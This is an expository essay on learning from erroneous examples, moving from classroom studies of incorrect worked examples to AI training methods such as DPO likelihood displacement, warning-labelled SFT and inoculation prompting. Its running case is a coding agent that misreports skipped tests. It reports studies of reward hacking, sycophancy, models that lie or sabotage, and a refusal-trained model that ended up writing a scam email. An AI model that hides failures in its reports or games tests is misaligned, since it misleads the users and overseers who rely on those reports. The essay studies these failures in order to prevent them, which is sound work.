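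Mixing correct and incorrect examples also did well over a whole school year. McGinn, Booth and Young (2017), in *The Interaction of Worked-Examples/ Self-Explanation Prompts and Time on Algebra Conceptual Knowledge*, gave some algebra classes worksheets with two correct and two incorrect examples and gave others ordinary problems. The example group started one point behind and finished five points ahead, with 57% against 52%. Every example class saw both kinds, so we can't tell from the trial how much the incorrect ones contributed. The results also cover only the 272 of 562 pupils who sat all four exams.

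The average benefit across the literature is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average advantage of incorrect examples was $g = 0.136$ ($g$ is nearly the same measure as $d$), which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The benefit was larger when pupils had to explain the error or read an explanation of it.

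*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. It found an effect of $g = 0.48$ across worked examples of all kinds, but correct examples alone did better than incorrect or mixed ones, and effects were smaller when pupils were prompted to explain the example. The two findings may be compatible. A correct solution already shows a pupil what to do, so explaining it may only take up time, whereas an incorrect solution is of little use to a pupil who never works out what is wrong with it. Researchers may also tend to use prompts with incorrect examples, which would make prompts look less effective. Neither average can separate these explanations, because each compares different studies.

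The kind of feedback matters too. Stark, Kopp and Fischer (2011) taught diagnosis to 153 medical students using example cases with or without errors, and gave them either detailed feedback or only the correct result. The students who had both the errors and the detailed feedback learned most. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reached a similar view after reviewing 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary the University of Maine at Presque Isle wrote for its teaching staff, the benefit depends on how the lesson uses the errors, on prompts and feedback, on the difficulty of the task and on what the learner already knows.

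### Whether pupils repeat the errors they see

A pupil could score better overall and still copy one or two of the mistakes in the examples. Barbieri and Silla checked for this by going back to the worksheets from an earlier trial by Barbieri and Booth (2020).

In that trial, 206 pupils in 11 algebra classes learned to solve quadratic equations such as $x^2 + 8x - 48 = 0$. To solve this one by factoring, a pupil needs two numbers that multiply to −48 and add up to 8, which are 12 and −4. The numbers 24 and −2 are a near miss, because they also multiply to −48 but add up to 22.

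One group saw a fictional pupil's correct solution and explained why 12 and −4 were right. Another saw the solution with 24 and −2 and explained why it was wrong. A third saw the correct solution and explained why 24 and −2 would not have worked. A control group solved problems without examples. After each example, pupils solved a similar problem on their own, and Barbieri and Silla counted how often they made the errors the lesson targeted.

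| What pupils did | Practice problems correct | Targeted errors made | Equation-solving test, points above control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems only | 32.6% | 12.3% | – |
| Explained a correct solution | 59.9% | 7.9% | 2.9 |
| Explained a displayed error | 52.3% | 8.9% | 12.1 |
| Explained a possible error beside a correct solution | 59.6% | 7.2% | 6.6 |

Pupils who had just seen an error were less likely than the control group to make it, even though they received no systematic feedback. Only their group beat the control group by a statistically significant margin on the final test of equation solving. All three example groups beat the control group by 9 to 10 points on a second test, which covered algebra concepts.

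The pupils who explained correct solutions, however, are a better comparison for detecting copying than the control group, which had no examples to learn from. They made slightly fewer targeted errors than the pupils who saw the errors, 7.9% against 8.9%. This difference is well within chance, but with about 48 worksheets per group and such variable scores, a true increase of three percentage points could also look like chance. Barbieri and Silla conclude that teachers' fear of copying is "unfounded". Their data rule out only a large effect, and only for pupils who explained the error as soon as they saw it, because no group looked at errors without explaining them.

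Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also sorted the fraction tutor students' mistakes by type, which gives a second check. One error shown in the incorrect solutions was adding or subtracting numerators and denominators separately, so that ¼ + ¼ becomes ²⁄₈. Students who saw incorrect solutions made this kind of error 46 times before the lesson and 12 times after it, while the other group made it 29 times before and 10 times after. Conceptual errors of all kinds fell from 107 to 47 with incorrect solutions and from 109 to 72 without them. The larger drop is suggestive but not statistically significant. Durkin's trial with 342 pupils also found no overall difference in how often they made errors based on misconceptions.

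All these lessons used common mistakes, which many of the learners were already making. The undergraduates had added numerators and denominators dozens of times before the tutor showed them someone else doing it. The studies therefore give good evidence that showing learners a familiar error doesn't entrench it, but much weaker evidence about errors that would never have occurred to them. A training set of subtle deceptions may contain many that would never have occurred to the model.

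### Wrong answers that people later remember as true

Wrong answers can do harm when nobody says that they are wrong. People can come to believe false statements they have seen in a test, which psychologists have studied since the 1920s as the "negative suggestion effect". A pupil who picks "salt water" in a multiple-choice question about compounds and never learns the right answer may write "salt water" when the question comes up again without options.

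Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students a multiple-choice test followed by a general-knowledge test with no options, and warned them not to guess on the second. Overall, students recalled more of the facts that the first test had covered. But the more wrong options they had read, the smaller this benefit was and the more often they gave one of those options as their answer. Butler and Roediger (2008) found that feedback after the multiple-choice test, whether immediate or delayed, increased correct answers and made students less likely to repeat the wrong options.

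A multiple-choice test presents wrong options as possibly correct, and someone who chooses one has in effect practised giving that answer. In the mathematics lessons, pupils know from the start that the solution is wrong and practise correcting it. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two sets of results. The material may also explain part of it, since a pupil who half remembers whether 0.25 or 0.7 is larger can work it out, but can't work out an isolated fact in the same way. A coding agent writing a report is more like the pupil comparing decimals, because it can check the test log.

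### What a model's training can copy from the classroom

Asking the learner to explain the error is fairly easy to reproduce in model training. A developer can show the model a test log and the report "every test that ran passed", and ask it to find what is missing, explain what the user would wrongly believe, and rewrite the report. Like training on labels alone, this doesn't directly make the misleading report more probable, provided the model's answer doesn't repeat it. SFT on examples that carry a warning does train the model to reproduce the misleading text, much like having pupils copy out "0.25 is larger than 0.7" under the heading "wrong".

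In the lesson on possible errors, pupils saw only correct solutions and explained why 24 and −2 would be wrong. They made as few targeted errors as any other group. A developer could likewise show the model only honest reports and ask it why leaving out the sentence about the 2 skipped tests would be misleading.

But a model that explains deception well may still deceive. The models that Ren and colleagues tested could acknowledge their own lies, and the weaker pupils in Heemsoth and Heinze's study understood wrong strategies better without getting better at fractions. In the classroom, pupils go straight from the explanation to a new problem. A model would do the equivalent by writing its own report on a new task, but training on a fixed set of explanations doesn't include that step.

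Feedback on such reports can also be copied, and the evidence for learning from one's own errors looks stronger than that for learning from other people's. Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia (2021), in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, review experiments in which making errors improved learning when correction followed. In workplace training, *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* reports that courses encouraging trainees to make errors had an advantage of $d = 0.80$ on new kinds of task, compared with 0.136 for studying someone else's errors. The tasks and comparison groups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results favour training a model on-policy, on its own reports.

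The difficulty is providing feedback as good as the fraction tutor's, which had a list of right and wrong answers and didn't let students move on until everything was correct. A program can similarly detect a skipped test by checking the report against the log. Most misleading statements have no such list, so the grader has to judge what a reader would come to believe.

A pupil's lack of motive to repeat an error is the hardest classroom condition to reproduce when training a model. A pupil gains nothing by believing that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, so has no reason to keep making the error once it is clear. A coding agent, however, may have learned from earlier training that reports of complete success receive higher scores. Explaining why a report misleads does not change those scores. The developer would have to change them separately, so that an agent loses nothing by admitting that 2 tests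 did not run.

The classroom studies count how often pupils make errors, which is similar to measuring how often a model lies. They have no similar measure of how often a model's lies succeed, because nobody asked the pupils to write a wrong solution that would fool a classmate. Studying errors probably does help someone write such a solution. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues used published research on the mistakes people make to find believable ones for their fictional characters.

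## Preference training when the good and bad answers are nearly alike

A preference pair sets a good answer beside a bad one, much as some of the mathematics lessons set a correct solution beside an incorrect one. Unlike the pupils, the model doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the bad one. Training only adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss, and this can happen in ways the developer didn't intend. When the two answers are nearly alike, training may make both less likely and some third answer more likely.

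### The loss rewards only a gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to training a separate model of people's preferences and then using reinforcement learning to satisfy it. By late 2025, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), it had become the most widely adopted method of preference-based alignment. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a dispreferred answer $y^-$, the loss is

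$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen reference model. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The number $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer has gained a lot on the dispreferred one.

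The reference probabilities never change, so the model can affect the loss only through the gap $\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. Suppose an honest test report starts with a log-probability of −20 and a misleading one with −22. Training might raise the honest report to −7 and leave the misleading one at −22. It might also lower the honest report to −25 and the misleading one to −40. In both cases the gap grows from 2 to 15 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24. But in the second case the model is about 150 times less likely to write the honest report than before training.

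Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, with the probability going to some third answer. This is called likelihood displacement. Rafailov and colleagues describe each update as making the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, which seems to rule this out. But both answers depend on the same weights, so a change that makes one less likely can also make the other less likely, especially if the model processes them in much the same way.

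### How Yes can gain when a model learns to prefer No to Never

Before it writes each token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every token in its vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. To get a token's score, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For example, we could invent a model with three tokens and a hidden state of (−1.2, 4), and train it to prefer No to Never.

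| Token | Output vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 5.2 | 65% | 4.7 | 56% |
| Never | (−2, 0.5) | 4.4 | 29% | 2.65 | 7% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 2.8 | 6% | 4.3 | 37% |

The gap between the scores of No and Never widens fastest when the hidden state moves along the difference between their output vectors, (−1, 1) − (−2, 0.5) = (1, 0.5). One full step takes the hidden state to (−0.2, 4.5) and produces the values in the right-hand columns. The gap grows from 0.8 to 2.05, which lowers the loss. But No becomes less likely, and Yes, which wasn't in the pair, becomes six times as likely as before.

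This happens because the first number in each output vector is negative for both No and Never, and more so for Never, so moving away from Never means moving towards Yes. The change is easy to miss at first, because halfway through the step No is at 67%, slightly higher than where it began. A second full step would leave No at 17% and Yes at 83%.

This example leaves out the changes that a real training run makes to the output vectors. On their own, those changes always make the preferred token more likely, and in a model this small they would be enough to keep No the most likely token. Only experiments can show whether displacement happens in real models.

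### Single-token tests

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement and looked for it in nearly the simplest possible setting. Each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model would say something like it, and the model answered with one token. After brief SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens.

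| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the preferred token | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | none |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The other rows may overstate the problem because they show the largest fall between any two training steps, not the fall from start to finish. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, Yes had gained 40 percentage points on average after 5 steps. By step 25, the largest gain was instead for lower-case "no", at 90 points. In the runs that trained Llama to prefer Sure to Yes, Sure itself had gained 86 points by the end. The swing towards the opposite meaning was often temporary, so its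 practical importance depends partly on when the developer stops training.

### Measuring similarity from the inside

Most answers have many tokens, and the model has a hidden state before each one. From an analysis of how these states change in training, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \right\|^2$$

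Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden states (large when the sums point the same way) minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A higher score means the model processes the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

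To test this, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in two public preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On the larger dataset, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred answers fell. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. Earlier researchers had blamed the falls on the number of characters that differ between the two answers, but that number predicted them very poorly.

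That last result matters for anyone collecting examples of subtle deception. Two reports that differ by one clause look nearly alike to their writer, but the model may represent them quite differently if it has learned to track what a report leaves out. It may also represent two reports in nearly the same way even though they share hardly any words.

### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

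Razin and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to what developers do. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from 2024 that already refused most dangerous requests, and tried to make it refuse more. The model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt. If only one was a refusal, they marked it as the better answer. If both or neither were refusals, an automatic scorer chose between them. Because the model already refused so often, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

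After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on new prompts. When asked for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama originally produced two polite refusals, but after training to prefer one over the other, it wrote the email. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so over-refusal would have seemed a likelier side effect.

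Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 of roughly 370. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one non-refusal, and training on them raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less.

Displacement may not always be a fault to eliminate, though it is usually treated as one. With the SFT term, Llama's preferred refusals gained 28.6 in log-probability on average. With filtering, they lost 27.7, which makes a typical refusal about a trillion times less likely word for word, yet the filtered model refused more often. There are many ways to refuse, and the probability must have gone to other refusals. Judging either method by the preferred answers alone would therefore have been misleading.

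### Pushing down what was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a related account based on what happens when training lowers an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. Lowering an answer's probability through softmax changes all the scores, and it raises the score of the most likely answer most. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 88.4%, 11.4% and 0.2%. The least likely answer lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely answer gained more than eight, nearly all of it from the middle answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect" and show that it gets stronger as the penalised answer becomes less likely.

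They looked for it in small open models with up to 2.8 billion weights. During DPO on a fixed dataset, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers and rewordings of them. The exception was the text made up of the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

Razin and colleagues doubt that squeezing is enough to explain displacement. Ren and Sutherland's proof assumes that the hidden state is fixed, in which case the upward push on the preferred answer always outweighs the squeeze, and the answer can't become less likely. For it to become less likely, the hidden state must also change, as it does in the example with No and Never. The two accounts fit together reasonably well if hidden states explain why the preferred answer becomes less likely and squeezing helps explain which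 answer becomes more likely.

Later work has mostly supported the link with similarity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a comparable result and shows the probability of preferred answers rising slowly before it falls. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants. But squeezing can also come from bad answers that the model already tells apart from good ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds this in models that handle images as well as text, where training keeps pushing these "easy negatives" down too hard. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that pushing down the dispreferred answer less strongly markedly reduces squeezing, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks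 for a different loss.

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't remove the problem. The models in Razin and colleagues' work generated the refusals themselves, and a milder version of the problem appears in reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to a question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied GRPO to small models on mathematics problems and found that some correct answers barely gained probability or even lost it. The smallest gains came on questions where the penalised answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, because the penalty applied to the good steps as well as the mistake. Removing every penalty lowered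 average performance by 1.3%, but reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did the most damage to the correct answers improved performance.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same problem in agents that use search tools. It reports that the problem gets worse when the wrong answer resembles a right one, or when the model had assigned the wrong answer a low probability. A clever wrong answer that is nearly right, taken from an outside dataset, could easily meet both conditions.

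### When near misses teach the most

All this seems to contradict Winston, whose program learned the most from examples that were almost arches. It also seems to contradict an experiment on preference pairs by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), described in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, to improve each answer with as few changes as possible. In one case the revision corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and kept the outline of the answer. They then paired each revision, as the preferred answer, with the original it improved. For comparison, they built a second dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answers from scratch.

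The results are changes in score on two versions of a test of hard questions, averaged over the whole training run. With DPO, the minimal revisions changed the score by −1.7 points on one version and +2.8 on the other. The answers written from scratch did much worse, at −6.9 and −4.4. The best averages in the study, +2.9 and +4.4, came from combining the minimal revisions with a different loss, APO-zero. DPO always pushes the good answer up and the bad answer down with equal strength, whereas APO-zero weakens each push separately as that answer's probability moves away from its starting value. Training can therefore keep raising the good answer after it has stopped pushing down a bad one that has already fallen a long way.

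So near misses taught the most, provided the loss also kept the preferred answer's probability from falling. As with the arches, a single relevant difference shows what made one answer better. But DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, and when the answers are similar, both probabilities are most likely to fall as the gap widens. This danger comes mostly from the loss, so a developer can change the loss and still benefit from the near-miss data.

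The pairs also differ in whether the answer labelled as bad is actually bad. Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals look like near misses, but a near miss in Winston's sense has to fall outside the concept, and "I can't help with that" and "I cannot write that email" are both refusals. Labelling one of them as bad is like showing Winston's program two good arches and saying that the second isn't one. In the restaurant pair, by contrast, only one answer had the correct count.

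The positive result calls for caution, partly because the minimally revised answers shared only 43% of their tokens with the originals, making them much less alike than two test reports that differ by a clause. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO's results depend mostly on the quality of the preferred answers, and that contrast helps largely by improving that quality. Quality can't be the whole explanation here, since training Llama with DPO on answers a stronger model wrote from scratch made it worse. In addition, the test measured knowledge and reasoning and did not require the model to be honest about its own work.

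### Where the probability goes in a test report

A developer might pair "every test that ran passed, but 2 did not run" with "every test that ran passed" and mark the longer report as preferred. The five shared words cancel out of the difference between the two reports, much as they would in a comparison between an expert and an anti-expert model. All the direct training pressure therefore falls on the comma or full stop after "passed".

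As with No and Never, the model can lower the loss by making the full stop much less likely, whether or not the comma becomes more likely. It might then write a semicolon and "2 were skipped", which is honest, or "and the code is ready to release", which is at least as misleading as the original.

The third answer is more likely to be honest if the model represents the two reports as differing in whether they mention the skipped tests. Training should then also raise the probability of other reports that mention them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence for this kind of spread, because a training step on one pair also raised the probability of rewordings of the preferred answer. If other honest reports gain in this way, it would be harmless for the preferred report to lose probability, as it was for the filtered refusals.

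The outlook is worse if the difference that stands out to the model is something else, such as a cautious tone, or if earlier training has made it habitually claim complete success. By Ren and Sutherland's account, training against a near miss that the model would hardly ever have written makes whatever it was already most likely to write even more likely. If that is "all 50 tests passed", training against a subtle deception produces more crude ones. The agent would lie more often but also get caught more often, because the test log would expose the lie. It would not have learned how to deceive subtly from the near miss. The developer's training curves would still look excellent, since the gap between the two reports would keep growing.

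Even a penalty that works as intended may be too narrow. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that a model penalised on a few sampled errors learns to avoid those particular outputs, not the whole class they belong to. This supports the worry that the agent would just switch to "no tests failed".

One of the remedies is poorly suited to deception. Ren and Sutherland weaken the squeeze by first running SFT on both answers, so that the dispreferred one is no longer unlikely when DPO starts. In their experiment, this made the model worse before DPO but better after it. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the ordinary version's 69% of the time. The dispreferred answers were reasonable replies to the question, so training on them did little harm. With near-miss deceptions, the same procedure would train the model to write misleading reports and then train it not to. The second stage might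 well make the model deceive less often, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the skill the model gained in the first.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' recipe carries less of this risk. A developer could collect the agent's own misleading reports, add only the missing sentence about the 2 skipped tests, and train on the pairs with a loss that favors the honest version. The dataset would then contain only deception the agent had already produced. To check whether the training worked, the developer would have to have the trained agent write new reports and count how many were honest, because neither the loss nor the probability of the preferred report would show this. The recipe also depends on somebody noticing that the original report left something out.

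## Bad examples labelled with warnings

DPO at least pushes against the bad answer. SFT on a bad example with a warning attached contains no such push, and it may also teach the model to write the warning. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent to write "do not report like this: every test that ran passed". If $w$ is the warning and $y$ the misleading report, training raises

$$\log p(w, y \mid x) = \log p(w \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, w)$$

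Training on a misleading report labelled with a warning makes the model more likely to write the warning, and more likely to follow it with the misleading report. The model may well have learned from other text that people read "do not" as a reason to avoid what follows, but this training doesn't reward it for avoiding the misleading report.

### Insecure code marked "do not use"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried this with insecure code. Enkhbayar trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on five kinds of text. Enkhbayar then asked the trained models for things like database queries and login code, and counted how many outputs contained the insecure patterns.

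| Training text | Insecure outputs | As a count out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 5 |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 25 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 23 |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 10 |
| Indirect mentions, for example in fiction | 23.3% | 7 |
| Clean code only | 10.0% | 3 |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give essentially no protection, because the rates with and without them are statistically indistinguishable. The paper doesn't state the sample size, but all six rates correspond to whole numbers of outputs out of 30. With samples that small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13, so the paper hasn't shown that warnings make no difference. The rise from 5 insecure outputs to 23 is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences,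 such as 10 or 3 against 5, could easily be.

The warning-trained model repeated the warning in every output, although only 76.7% of the outputs were insecure. So it may have learned to show bad code and warn about it, as the equation would predict. The warning matters even more for deception, because a report that said "this report is misleading: every test that ran passed" would mislead hardly anyone. To find out whether the model had become more dangerous, Enkhbayar would have had to stop it from writing the warning and count the insecure outputs again.

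The paper's explanation is that language models represent describing a flaw and committing it in the same way. The evidence is from a different small model, Gemma-2-2B, analysed with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. One feature linked to code execution reached a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 when it wrote secure code. But insecure code is present in both conditions, so we would expect them to share features. Comparing describing with doing would require prose about the flaw that contains no code. A shared feature also doesn't rule out another one that represents the warning.

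The evidence is also limited because it comes from one author's work on small models and doesn't involve deception. One follow-up test of different prompts starts from an insecure rate of 7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% figure. The result is a good reason not to rely on warnings, but it doesn't establish that they are useless.

### Marks that the model can't write

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already tried labelling bad text during training and then starting the model off with a "good" label when it generated text. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text, and a special token before the sentence marked it as good or bad. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they also set the probability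 of generating either token to zero in the tests for toxic language and personal information, so the model couldn't produce the "bad" token and then write a bad sentence.

The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, even though the toxic sentences were still in the training data. The marks also worked better than leaving out the most toxic documents, which supports the optimistic view that a model can learn from bad examples what to avoid. That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the filter judged whole documents by their average score and so let through toxic sentences in otherwise acceptable documents.

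The marks were less effective when they were added later in training. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 when the marks were there from the beginning, and 0.0018 or 0.0023 when the model had first trained on unmarked text. Developers who train against deception normally start with a model that has already trained on most of the internet, so the less effective case applies to them. The models could still produce toxic text. When another model searched for prompts that would produce it, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds without levelling off.

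*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a later version that inserts a warning token at various points in unsafe text. During generation, the software steers away from continuations that make this token likely. The method uses the model's tendency to write warnings, which made Enkhbayar's result so hard to interpret, as a kind of detector. For this to work on near misses, the scorer would first have to identify what a report leaves out.

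### Asking for the bad behaviour

A developer can also pair a bad example with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added such instructions to the prompts during SFT and removed them for testing. Each of their four datasets taught something useful along with something unwanted.

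| Model | What the training data showed | What the added instruction conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Code that returns the expected answer to one visible test and fails on other inputs | Write code that passes only this test |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that always score high if they mention ambiance | Reviews about ambiance score higher |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Praise for a user whose answer to a maths problem is always right | Behave as if the user's answer is correct |
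| Qwen-2-7B | Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a mean and disrespectful reply |

In all four settings, models trained with suitable instructions showed the unwanted behaviour less often at test time than models trained on the same data without them. Every training example in the coding task was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, did much worse, so a change of prompt between training and testing can't alone explain the effect.

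The method is sensitive to wording. For the maths problems, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made it much less effective. Longer training may also weaken it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of those 90 answers, it said Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these said Hitler in at most 1% of replies when the instruction was removed.

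### Why a request may work where a warning doesn't

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by how much is left for training to change. Roughly,

$$\Delta = k\,(D - E)$$

where $D$ is how often the behaviour appears in the training data, $E$ is how often the untrained model shows it when given the instruction, and $\Delta$ is the resulting increase when the instruction is absent. The factor $k$ measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it, and in a small test it was usually close to 1. Suppose all the training examples cheat and $k$ is 1. If the untrained model cheats 5% of the time with a neutral prompt, training adds 95 points. If a request already makes it cheat 90% of the time, training adds only 10.

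The instructions that brought out the most bad behaviour before training tended to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across the four settings. The coding-task figure comes from another model, Mixtral, because the untrained Qwen model ignored the instructions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives much the same account for preference training.

By this formula, a prompt that forbids cheating is the worst choice if the training data contains cheating, because it lowers $E$ and training then has to change the model more. Anthropic seems to have found this in reinforcement learning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that strict prompts against cheating made the models more likely to sabotage and lie.

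A label like "DO NOT USE: insecure code" in the training text should lead a model to predict insecure code next, even though it is worded as a prohibition. On the formula alone, such a label should work about as well as a request for insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a plain description can be enough. Telling the model that its code "often has a subtle error of some sort" prevented broader misbehaviour after training on insecure code, while a similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

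Enkhbayar's warnings most likely failed because the model learned to write them itself. It produces its own cue in every answer and then continues as it did in training, whereas an inoculated model writes bad code only when a user asks for it, which few users do. In terms of the first equation, inoculation puts $w$ in the prompt and trains only on $\log p(y \mid x, w)$, so the model never learns to supply $w$.

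*Believe It or Not* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing a warning with a request. Its experiments used models trained on tens of thousands of invented documents, for instance about a drug for the nerve disease ALS that supposedly won unanimous approval. Adding a disclaimer to each document saying that it was false made the models less likely to believe outlandish claims, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were false. Moving the disclaimer into the user's message in a chat didn't help with the plausible claims either.

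A system prompt that summarised the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true did work. Once the prompt was gone, the model no longer believed them. The paper suggests that training had changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary truthful behaviour alone. A simpler possibility is that the model could read the facts in the prompt and so had little need to store them. However, the longest disclaimers on the documents also summarised the false facts and still failed on the plausible ones, which makes the instruction to pretend look important. The failure on plausible facts is a concern for anyone labelling near misses, because near misses are plausible by design.

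### The behaviour is still there

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful advice under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Some of that may be obedience, since a model told to be evil may behave badly even without such training.

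In Dubiński and colleagues' Hitler experiment, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies. Obedience can't explain this, because the instruction means the opposite of the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented marker word, where negating the instruction often still produced the bad behaviour. A prompt's wording only partly predicts what it will trigger. Kwon and colleagues made better predictions by measuring how closely the model's hidden state resembled its state during training (a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of the texts). *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a variant that reduces this unintended triggering compared with the standard method but doesn't eliminate it.

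One dataset from Dubiński and colleagues consisted of confident, obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, which is fairly close to lying. With the training instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on wrong answers written by another model, and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own lies also removed the effect of prompts that only resembled the instruction. This fits the formula, because a model's own lies are more predictable to it than another model's.

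A developer could apply inoculation to near misses by pairing "every test that ran passed" with a request to hide the skipped tests. The agent should then write such reports less often by default than if it had trained on them without the request. But inoculation mostly limits the damage from bad data, and a developer who collects near misses as negative examples usually wants an agent that is more honest than before. That developer can also just leave the near misses out. Inoculation is most useful when the same examples also teach something valuable.

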